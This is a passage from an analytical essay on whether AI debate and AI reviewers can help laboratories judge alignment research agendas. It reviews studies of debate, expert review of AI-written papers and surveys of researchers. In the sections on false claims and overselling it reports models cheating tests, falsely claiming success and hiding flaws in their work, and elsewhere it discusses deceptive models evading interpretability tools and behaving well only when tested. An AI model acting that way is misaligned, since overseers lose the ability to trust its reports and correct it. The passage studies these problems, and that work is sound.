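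But even if the debaters' skills cancel out, the verdict may still be wrong, because if V is zero, the judge is left with what she already believed. Something similar happened in the study of little-known facts, where the same debates pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it started with. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the experimenters gave it a true general belief about a topic, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when they gave it a false one.

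The debaters' skills may not cancel out either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second, so its debaters wrote each round simultaneously. In the mathematics training, the two debaters were copies of one model, but one always attacked and the other always defended, and attacking at length was the better way to win. If false claims in some field are simpler or more dramatic than true ones, F could exceed T even when the developer matches the debaters evenly.

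Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people, not true arguments with false ones, so their study doesn't show which side of a debate has the advantage. It does suggest that T and F are both large, in which case a small imbalance between them could outweigh weak evidence. Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate is encouraging, but their judges could rely on quotations from a text that settled the question. When two AIs debate an alignment agenda, V is often small, because the decisive evidence would have to come from a system nobody has built. The word limits that worked in mathematics might reduce the imbalance but wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

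### How close the tested questions come to a choice between agendas

Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits of debate carry over to fields without checkable answers. They expect an AI judge to find it much harder in those fields to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could expose a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they call this a hypothesis that their experiments didn't test.

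Forecasts would be a closer test of judging alignment research than code, because the judge has to reason about something that hasn't happened yet and the answer isn't known until later. None of the experiments described here used forecasts. The table lists what they covered.

| Kind of question | Source of the correct answer | What debate achieved | How a choice between alignment agendas differs |
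|---|---|---|---|
| A story hidden from the judge | The text | Large gains with skilled debaters | No text contains the answer |
| Programming problems and logic puzzles | Test cases or a stored solution | Elasky and colleagues: gains of 7 to 16 points for three pairs of models, none for two | Nobody can run the test until the future system exists |
| Competition mathematics, used for training | A stored final answer | Kenton and colleagues: highest accuracy of 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic | Developers have no stored answers to tell them whether training is working |
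| Disputed claims about COVID-19 | Published research | Rahman and colleagues: accuracy up from 63.2% to 70.1% | Much of the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet |
| Little-known science and technology | Established facts | Human accuracy up from 41.3% to 57.6%, mixed results for AI judges | The experts disagree too |
| Which chatbot replies people prefer | Recorded preferences | No better than guessing, with or without debate | An agenda can fail even if everyone prefers it |
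| Subjective questions | None | Nobody can calculate accuracy | One agenda may really be better, whatever people think |
| A choice between alignment agendas | None when the laboratory has to choose | Not tested in these experiments | |

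## How well people judge research written by AI

Debate is only worth adding if people judge research better with it. Researchers have begun to measure how well people judge AI-written research, though mostly on empirical work, where experiments help the judge.

### Two papers and their expert reviewers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of a research paper that wasn't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. They then asked researchers who had written the original paper to review what the agents wrote. These reviewers knew the question very well after working on it for months.

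They did this with two papers. One was about whether developers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each one by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is becoming less accurate on new data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power for experiments.

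With almost no help, the agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. But the reviewers gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the detector paper 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"), and both reviewers were confident in their verdicts.

Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detector paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. He knew from experience that those signals fail, so he believed the experiments but not the conclusion. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the agent had hand-picked its five traits and measured them in a way that might be circular. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words typical of it.

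AI reviewers that saw only the finished papers raised much the same objections, but listed them among many minor complaints. They were also more lenient, mostly recommending a "weak reject". The agents gave all the complaints similar weight and responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

The experts mainly added a sense of which flaws were fatal. This partly supports critics who say judging research takes a researcher's understanding, although someone who started from the AI reviewers' list would have had far fewer flaws left to find. A critic in a debate would have a reason to put the fatal flaw first, because one decisive objection is enough to win, but Kirgis and colleagues didn't test this.

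Kirgis and colleagues say they could study only two papers because each careful review takes days and needs an expert on the exact question. If a review takes two working days, one expert would need about eight years to review 1,000 papers.

Two papers are also too few to show how often agents succeed. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar mistakes when it tried the detector question, so the failures are less likely to be peculiar to one model. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent.

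The study provides even less evidence about the reviewers' error rate. Both papers were plainly bad, so the results show that experts can reject obvious failures, but not whether they would reject a persuasive paper with a hidden flaw or accept a good one. Kirgis and colleagues make the same point about their AI reviewers, which may reject every paper.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

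A laboratory has to choose a research agenda before it has the results. The closest evidence on this kind of judgement comes from two studies at Stanford University. In the first, experts rated research ideas before they were carried out, and scored those written by an AI higher than those written by human experts. In the second, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out some of the same ideas to test whether the ratings would hold up.

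An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random idea from one of them. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Each spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

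| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before researchers carried out the ideas, the AI ideas scored 0.8 points higher overall than the human ideas. Afterwards, the human ideas scored 0.6 points higher. With so few ideas, that second difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures.

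*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the reasoning behind this study, notes that Si and colleagues ruled out the researchers' changes as the cause of the gap. People who rate an idea on paper often have to guess what the experiments will show, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results. The AI agent had also started from 4,000 rough ideas per topic and ranked the remaining ones in a tournament. This selection favours overrated ideas, which may account for part of the drop.

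Subtracting two points from every AI idea's score would correct the average, but it wouldn't help a laboratory choose among those ideas. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score before it was carried out was mostly a weak predictor of its score afterwards. For excitement, the AI ideas that scored higher beforehand even tended to score lower afterwards.

The AI ideas in these results came from a model that is now old, and a newer one may have better ideas or be better at making poor ones sound good. The final scores are still reviewers' opinions, from reviews that took 52.5 minutes on average. All the ideas were about language models and related software, and only six of the 43 were about safety.

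Even so, the experts in the study had an easier task than a laboratory judging an alignment agenda. They rated projects that a researcher could finish within three months, in a field where experiments are routine. An alignment agenda may take years and is much harder to test, so a high rating for one written by AI is weak evidence that it will succeed.

A laboratory can judge a research idea better if it pays for a trial first. At the study's rates, a trial costs about $2,700 per idea, which covers 103 hours of work and a completion bonus but not computing power. But a trial tests only the empirical part of a research agenda.

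### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes trust an AI's result without judging the argument themselves. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For these results, it doesn't matter how persuasive the model is or whether it meant to mislead, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript.

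Results without a formal check depend on expert readers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or years to review a major result. OpenAI warned that proofs without a formal check might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others. These seventeen manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but they include only problems people had already found, so the true error rate could be much higher.

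A correct proof may also be less new or important than its publisher claims. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an earlier release, included a Lean proof for every result, though Lean cannot detect whether a proof uses ideas from other papers without citing them. OpenAI had said that the main problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. But Scientific American reports that, according to experts who read the nearly 250 pages, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

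A proof also doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI said that nearly every October manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, but didn't publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results. Even if every published proof is correct, people need to know how the model found them to predict how reliable it will be on work that nobody can check.

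In alignment research, Lean could confirm a theorem about debate, but not that human judges meet the theorem's assumptions.

### False claims of success

Developers can measure one kind of dishonesty by giving a model a coding task that is impossible to do honestly. The experimenters then know that any apparent success is false. Two 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, include tests of this kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites their results:

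- Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests of its code 45% of the time.
- GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had completed the task in 29% of samples.

These figures don't show which model is more honest, because one counts attempts to fool an automatic test and the other counts false reports. A model could cheat a test and then admit it. The rates also depend on the instructions. Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* reports that telling Opus 4.7 not to cheat cut its rate from 45% to 12.5%, while a similar prompt reduced Opus 4.6's rate only to 37.5%.

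Both rates apply only to impossible tasks, so they don't measure how much of the models' ordinary work is fraudulent. They suggest why claims of success become less reliable as tasks get harder. Suppose a model completes every possible task and falsely claims success on 29% of the impossible ones. About 3% of its claims of success are false if 10% of its tasks are impossible, and about 22% are false if half are. In open-ended research, nobody knows beforehand what share of the tasks is impossible.

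### Overselling unfinished work

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, describes less blatant behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very difficult tasks and with little supervision. He thinks these conditions make the problems more common than in ordinary use.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it could be interrupted while running. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model presented the leftover code as a way to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. When he asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

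Asking the model directly often exposed such problems. Another model built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer, and showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample without comment. When he asked the model whether it saw any issues, it immediately named the flaw. He told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out problems in their own work, because doing so would lose them reward.

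Greenblatt also had separate AIs review the work. This helped, but the reviewers sometimes believed a misleading write-up, occasionally even when he told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it concealed. Some projects in which the AI cheated achieved less than honest ones but looked better, so a good review could be a poor sign of progress. With prompts and reviews tailored to the task, he solved roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of another. Reviewers seemed to become less reliable when the AI doing the project was already using reviews to guide its work, as Goodhart's law would predict.

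This is mainly one person's experience, and Greenblatt often couldn't tell whether a model was misleading him or had made an innocent mistake. Kirgis and colleagues saw more honest behaviour. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Nguyen rejected the detector paper but called its honesty commendable. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case. Both papers were still bad, so even an honest model's research would need to be judged.

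People can catch many of these errors fairly easily because they can check the claim directly, by running the program, opening the dataset or seeing whether the old code is still in use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that this may change as developers give AIs tasks that are harder to verify. The experts who rated research ideas on paper already had this problem, since there were no results to check yet.

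Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problems he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought it very likely that similar problems would persist on tasks where human experts often disagree and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it.

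## Who can judge when alignment researchers disagree on fundamentals

Human experts often disagree about which alignment agenda is best, and they also disagree about what would count as progress.

Two debaters can settle whether a proof is valid because they and the judge accept the same rules for a valid step. A debate about research agendas needs a similar standard. Suppose one agenda halves how often models lie in tests, while another produces a definition of deception that applies to any possible system. The judge can't compare them until she decides whether reducing lies in today's models helps align much more capable ones.

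Leike admitted in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that the best available measure of conceptual alignment work is other researchers' opinion, which he called "pretty flawed" because they largely disagree. He hoped that numerical measures would help, but conceded that researchers also disagree about whether those measures point in the right direction, even if everyone can confirm that a score has improved.

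This is a problem for the plan's target, an AI that does alignment research as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith asks, "according to who?" He notes that the same question applies to physics, since some people believe the Earth is flat. But physicists can answer with predictions that anyone can check, while nobody in alignment can yet do that for claims about superintelligence. Carlsmith also notes that the field is young, so more research might reduce the disagreement. If it doesn't, he thinks some of the people making critical decisions could easily stay wrong about alignment even with far more time and resources than they will have.

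### Whether today's methods will carry over

Alignment researchers disagree mainly about what tests on current models reveal about much more capable ones. Some expect methods that work now to keep working, with adjustments. Others expect a break at some higher level of capability, after which earlier successes are weak evidence that a method will still work.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, belongs to the first group. He told Transformer that he quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because new models cost so much and improve so smoothly that none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from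 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

Yudkowsky is the best-known member of the second group. Carlsmith collects and answers the reasons researchers give for expecting a break. A more capable AI might behave well only when it recognises a test, or it might have problems that weaker models never had. Developers who keep adjusting a model until their tests find nothing wrong may only have taught it to hide the problem. Carlsmith accepts that all of these can happen, but he doesn't think they make experiments useless. For example, if a new system can't immediately take over, people can study that system instead of relying on its predecessors.

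Many researchers stand somewhere between the two groups, since a researcher can accept that the trend is real and still doubt that it is good enough. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls the transition to an automated alignment researcher "pretty continuous", yet he expects that many current approaches won't work the same way once people can't follow what a model is doing. Greenblatt says that oversight methods have done better than he expected, but that a lot "starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

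### One result and two readings

Leike's strongest recent evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI tries to provoke misbehaviour and another scores the result. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the two Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. One kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero after some simple additions to the training data.

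Suppose two researchers each start with a 50% chance that the training method behind these scores will also work on a much more capable successor. Both think that a method which will work then has a 90% chance of producing good scores now. They disagree about a method that will fail then. The first researcher thinks its faults would usually show already, so it has only a 20% chance of good scores. The second thinks the faults appear only at higher capability, and gives it an 80% chance. After good scores, their estimates that the method will work are

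0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82% and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%.

| Chance that the method will work on the successor | Before the audit | After good scores | After bad scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who expects methods to carry over | 50% | 82% | 11% |
| Researcher who expects a break | 50% | 53% | 33% |

Neither researcher has made a mistake in reasoning. Further audits would barely change the second researcher's mind, because they would all miss a fault that appears only at higher capability. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, some fixes still worked on larger models, but that evidence has the same limitation because those models were also far from superhuman.

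Both groups worry when a method scores badly. Leike made a similar point when he wrote that failure on "easy mode" would be a reason to expect failure on hard mode, though success on easy mode wouldn't guarantee success on hard mode. A debate that reveals a failed test can therefore persuade judges from either group to reject a method, even if no successful test would persuade both groups to trust it.

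Some experiments bear on the disagreement itself. Anthropic found a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. Removing the data produced a model that was less aware of tests and also less misaligned. This counts against the suspicion that the model scored well mainly because it knew it was being tested. Someone who expects a break can accept that and still doubt that the same check would work on a model better at concealing what it knows.

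### What the surveys show

The largest of these surveys to focus on alignment researchers is AE Studio's 2024 *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which about 125 of them answered. They generally didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. They were most hopeful about interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluations of what models can do, less hopeful about having AI solve alignment, and least hopeful about theory. In written answers, respondents complained that the field had no consensus on strategy and no objective measure of a project's impact.

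These answers measure the division only indirectly, since a person may doubt that the field is on track because they think it is too small. The respondents volunteered after seeing posts on two online forums, and about 60% had been in the field for less than two years.

CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking*, a 2026 poll by a group that works on building compassion into AI, asked more directly whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Among forum users who voted, 84% leaned towards yes. A panel of 14 researchers was nearly balanced, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5 and a standard deviation of 2.6. One panellist thought hiding would be a problem only under strong training pressure or if the AI had a lot of control over training. But a commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 mainly studied animal welfare or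 digital minds, so the panel can't show how alignment researchers as a whole are divided.

*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate research areas in AI reliability and security. They disagreed most about areas that build safety mechanisms, and less about those that evaluate risks. Their ratings of several foundational areas also varied widely, particularly on how tractable the work is, which a judge has to assess when choosing between agendas.

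A laboratory could look for neutral judges among AI experts outside alignment, but they are divided too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying in operation. An outsider might have less of a stake in the dispute but need much more explanation from the debaters.

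None of these surveys gives a reliable percentage of researchers on each side, but they do show that a laboratory couldn't expect judges picked at random from the field to agree on fundamentals.

### Kuhn's paradigms

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, described a similar difficulty in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists in a mature field share a paradigm, a set of model achievements from which they learn which problems matter and what a solution looks like. When two paradigms compete, each side judges by the standards it learned from its own. Eighteenth-century chemists could use the phlogiston theory to explain why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Lavoisier's new chemistry better explained changes in weight during burning, but gave up the older explanation of why metals are alike. Which theory looked more successful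 depended partly on what a chemist thought chemistry had to explain.

If this applies to alignment, a debate would be unable to settle which agenda is better, because the judge already holds one side's standard. A researcher who expects methods to carry over to more capable systems learned what success looks like from experiments that improved real models. One who expects them not to carry over may instead want an explanation of why a method would work on any system, however capable.

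The main reply from philosophers of science is that rivals still share standards such as accuracy and consistency, so both sides count bad predictions and contradictions against a theory. Kuhn agreed in a 1973 lecture and added scope, simplicity and fruitfulness to these standards. But he said that scientists can apply the same standards differently and give them different weight. Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. It explained the planets' backward loops more simply, but it conflicted with the physics of the time. An astronomer who cared most about consistency with physics had a reason to reject it. Astronomers could prefer the Sun-centred view for its accuracy only after Kepler had revised it and observers had compared his predictions with the sky.

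Alignment researchers have more common ground than Kuhn's original argument suggests. They run experiments on the same models and can usually agree on whether an experiment was done properly. Carlsmith reports that even Yudkowsky makes an exception for interpretability, because people "can actually see the results" and verify them. AE Studio also found that researchers predicted quite accurately how their colleagues would rank research directions, so they at least know what the others think.

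But both sides want to be accurate about systems that don't exist, so they can't make a comparison like Kepler's. They have to rely on the other standards and on their sense of which past cases the future will resemble. Personality may influence that too. AE Studio could predict researchers' positions from their personality and moral outlook better than chance. People who preferred smaller rewards sooner were also slightly more favourable to theory, but the correlation was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation and could easily be a coincidence in an exploratory survey that compared many traits.

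### One debate before two judges

Suppose a laboratory is considering an interpretability agenda. Researchers would trace the internal mechanism a model uses when it deceives people, and the laboratory would release a new model only if their tools found no such mechanism at work. An advocate and a critic debate the plan before two judges. Ana expects today's methods to carry over, and Ben expects a break. (This debate, too, is invented.)

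The advocate says that the tools found planted deception in 18 of 20 test models. The critic objects that in six of those models the researchers knew beforehand where to look. Both judges confirm this in the records and count only the other 14 models. The tools found deception in 12 of them.

Next, the critic suggests that the tools may detect something that accompanies deception without causing it. The advocate cites an experiment in which researchers switched the mechanism off and the model stopped deceiving. Both judges accept this as good evidence that the mechanism causes deception. The critic then presents a model that learned to deceive through a different mechanism, which the tools missed. The advocate replies that its developers had trained it for weeks to evade the tools, and that no model has evaded them without such training. Ana and Ben check this and believe it.

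Ana and Ben disagree about the advocate's next step, which is to conclude that the successor won't escape the tools either. Ana thinks hiding would first appear in a clumsy form that people would notice, so she finds its absence in every model so far reassuring. Ben thinks a model needs to understand its own internals before it can hide anything in them, and no model tested so far does, so he would expect to see no hiding today whether or not the successor will hide. Ana votes for the plan and Ben votes against it, although they agree on every fact in the transcript.

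More rounds of debate won't help while the advocate can offer only more results from current models. Ana would reconsider if a current model hid its deception without being trained to. Ben would reconsider if a model that understood its own internals tried to hide something and failed, but the laboratory has no such model.

Both judges can still agree on a narrower rule that the laboratory should stop the release if the tools find deception. Ben objects only to treating a lack of findings as permission to release. The narrower rule justifies some funding for the agenda, but the laboratory can't use it to decide when a model is safe to release.

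The choice of judge also affects what the debaters learn in training. If the laboratory trains an AI judge on Ana's verdicts, the debaters will learn to cite trends across past models. If it uses Ben's, they will learn to look for ways the next model differs. A judge trained on both would have to guess which standard applied, unless somebody specified it.

### What a laboratory could do about it

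The simplest remedy is a panel with members from both sides, which prevents a laboratory from quietly choosing a judge who will give the answer it wants. But the result of a vote then depends on how many seats each side gets, and averaging the members' estimates gives a figure that neither side believes. The average of the 82% and 53% estimates above is about 68%, which is too cautious if Ana is right and too confident if Ben is.

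Discussion among the members may not fix this. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) tested groups of AI models that deliberated together. In three of four studies, the group failed to beat a member that was systematically better than the others. In forecasting, for instance, Google's Gemini alone was more accurate than the group. The remaining study, on detecting sabotage in 25 transcripts, was inconclusive because Anthropic's model had the best results but beat the group on only 12 transcripts. Google's model was the least accurate in that study.

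These were AIs, and people may deliberate better. The results still suggest that a laboratory should follow its best judge when it knows who that is, and that it can't identify that judge from success in another field. Nobody has a track record of predictions about superintelligence. A panel could instead require unanimity, which makes sense for decisions about releasing a dangerous system because a wrong approval does more harm than a delay. If the panel chose research agendas this way, however, either side could block almost everything the other valued.

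Another remedy is to have the debaters argue from the judge's premises. The advocate would stop telling Ben that models improve smoothly, and try to show that the tools would be useful even if they didn't. It might argue that the tools could catch a model while it was still learning to hide. This avoids an argument that neither debater can win, and may reveal that a judge's premises don't support the verdict she expected. However, it leaves those premises unexamined. If Ana is wrong about smooth progress, a debater who assumes it will lead her to a wrong conclusion that seems well supported. The method also rewards AIs for learning what each judge believes, which is close to the sycophancy that developers are trying to remove.

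Finally, the laboratory could report a separate verdict for each set of premises. The report on the training method would put the chance of success at 82% if failures show up early and 53% if they don't. This is the most honest of the three remedies, and the laboratory can use it to identify choices that are good whether or not failures show up early, such as stopping a release when the tools find deception. But it becomes unwieldy when researchers disagree about several things, because five independent yes-or-no premises produce 32 verdicts.

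It also leaves the decision to whoever reads the report. If the laboratory wants at least a 75% chance that the method will work, it can go ahead only if it puts the chance that Ben's view is right below about 25%. A manager under pressure to release the model has a reason to choose a low number, and the debate can't show that the number is wrong.

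## What long human debates on alignment strategy achieved

Ana and Ben are invented, but since 2008 real researchers have argued in public about how useful the past is as a guide to advanced AI, sometimes for months and at book length. If argument alone could settle such questions, some of them should have agreed by now.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on fast takeoff

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how quickly AI would overtake people. Yudkowsky thought that an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI could build a better one, and so on, until one system was able to take over the world. This might take weeks or even hours. The debaters called this rapid takeover "foom", and others call it a hard takeoff. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*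 explains. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, each building on the others' work.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, with guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. There was no judge, and neither man had to answer any particular point. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts, along with later material such as a transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. It is more than 700 pages long.

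Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other, although Hanson had earlier argued, in a paper with the economist Tyler Cowen, that honest truth-seekers who know each other's opinions shouldn't go on disagreeing. Hanson was still writing about the dispute in 2014, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Much of the dispute was about which past events the arrival of AI would resemble, and neither could show that his choice was the right one. Hanson looked to economic history, while Yudkowsky looked to the evolution of human intelligence, which gave one species power over the rest.

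### The 2021 conversations

In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a series of long online text chats between Yudkowsky and less pessimistic researchers. Colleagues joined in.

Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, discussed with Yudkowsky whether an AI powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe would itself have to be dangerous. Yudkowsky thought that the ability to find plans for achieving very difficult things makes a system dangerous, whatever its builders want it for. Ngo thought an AI might be able to do valuable alignment research without pursuing large-scale goals of its own. He pressed Yudkowsky for predictions that Yudkowsky's theory had made in advance. Yudkowsky doubted that he could convey his reasons in a short abstract argument, and thought people had to work through many examples to understand them. The two men understood their differences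 better by the end but still disagreed.

If Yudkowsky was right about how people come to understand his view, debate would have trouble with that view too. Barnes and Christiano had already noted that debate suits step-by-step reasoning better than knowledge gained from many examples.

Christiano's conversation with Yudkowsky returned to the speed of takeoff. Christiano expected AI to have large and visible effects on the economy for some years before it became powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky expected much less warning. They tried to find events on which they could bet, so that the world could decide between them. Yudkowsky named three that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own:

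- The world economy doubles within four years at some point before the world ends.
- A developer spends $10 trillion on training one AI model.
- Programmers of a certain ordinary skill earn $10 million a year.

Christiano was happy to bet on fast economic growth. But he didn't expect many programmers ever to earn such salaries, or anyone to spend $10 trillion on one model until people had dealt with the alignment problem. Even after long conversations, Yudkowsky had partly misjudged what Christiano's view implied. Christiano also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could take a comparable risk. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), he reports that they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

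### The odds on an Olympiad gold medal

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one sharp disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students try six very hard problems. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano, who later treated Yudkowsky's estimate as exactly 16%, gave an 8% chance. He separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

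Christiano initially put the chance of an AI winning the gold medal at less than 4%. He raised his estimate after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, according to his comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page on the betting site Manifold. This is one of the few clear changes of mind in the exchange, and it came from information he could look up.

Because both men thought a gold medal unlikely, the outcome could reveal little about whose judgement was better. Suppose an observer trusts the two equally beforehand. If an AI wins gold, she should give Yudkowsky's judgement a weight of

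0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08) ≈ 67%.

If no AI wins gold, she should give Christiano's a weight of

0.92 / (0.92 + 0.84) ≈ 52%.

Christiano at first published a similar calculation as a recommendation. He withdrew the recommendation when a commenter objected that neither man had spent much time thinking about the Olympiad.

Yudkowsky won the bet. In July 2025, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini scored 35 points out of 42, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit, and the contest's graders marked its work. OpenAI announced a system that had solved the same five. Christiano confirmed the result, and the Manifold bet closed in December. But people had spent years arguing over the bet's terms, such as whether an AI finished after the July contest would count.

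Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his chance of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he said the result would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, or on whether progress is smooth in fields where many people compete, since few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

The medal was also less informative than it sounds. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the exam was unusually lopsided. On an Olympiad coach's difficulty scale, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. AI systems had already solved problems rated 30 and 40. If the exam had included the usual two hard problems, the same systems might have missed the gold medal. Christiano had anticipated this in 2022, when he said that an AI with four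 attempts might well get one easy exam.

Both sides can fit the result into their view of takeoff. Yudkowsky's supporters can say that AI improved faster than Christiano expected. Christiano's supporters can point out that AI had reached the silver-medal standard the year before, and that both systems failed on the hardest problem, as Christiano had predicted. When the result came in, one commenter on Christiano's post could no longer remember what beliefs had led the two men to disagree. The medal also doesn't show whether people can align a very capable AI.

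### AGI Ruin and Christiano's reply

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, with more than 40 numbered points on why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied that month with numbered lists of where he agreed and disagreed. He agreed that AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity. However, he thought Yudkowsky was conflating the claim that people must align the first really dangerous AI correctly on the first try with the claim that they can't learn anything useful from failures in earlier systems. Christiano accepted something like the first claim but not the second. He also repeated his view that checking research is easier than doing it.

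Again there was no judge, and Christiano didn't try to answer every point. His reply didn't bring the two sides together, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Christiano's distinction is still useful to readers who found the argument in *AGI Ruin* convincing, even if Yudkowsky rejects it. They can check whether that argument depends on the second claim, and then ask whether developers have learned anything from the failures of current models.

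### Two studies that measured who moved

It's unclear whether participants in the public debates changed their views slightly, because most didn't state probabilities before and after. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran two studies that did record participants' probabilities before and after debate.

The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants, 89 of them experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war. The other 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

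Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters discussed the subject for four months without either group materially changing the other's views. By the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups disagreed most about AI.

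Karger and colleagues think this is hard to explain if the participants were carefully weighing evidence, and easier to explain if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no outcome will soon embarrass them. In support, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. This explanation may be right about those participants, but it doesn't show which forecasts were wrong.

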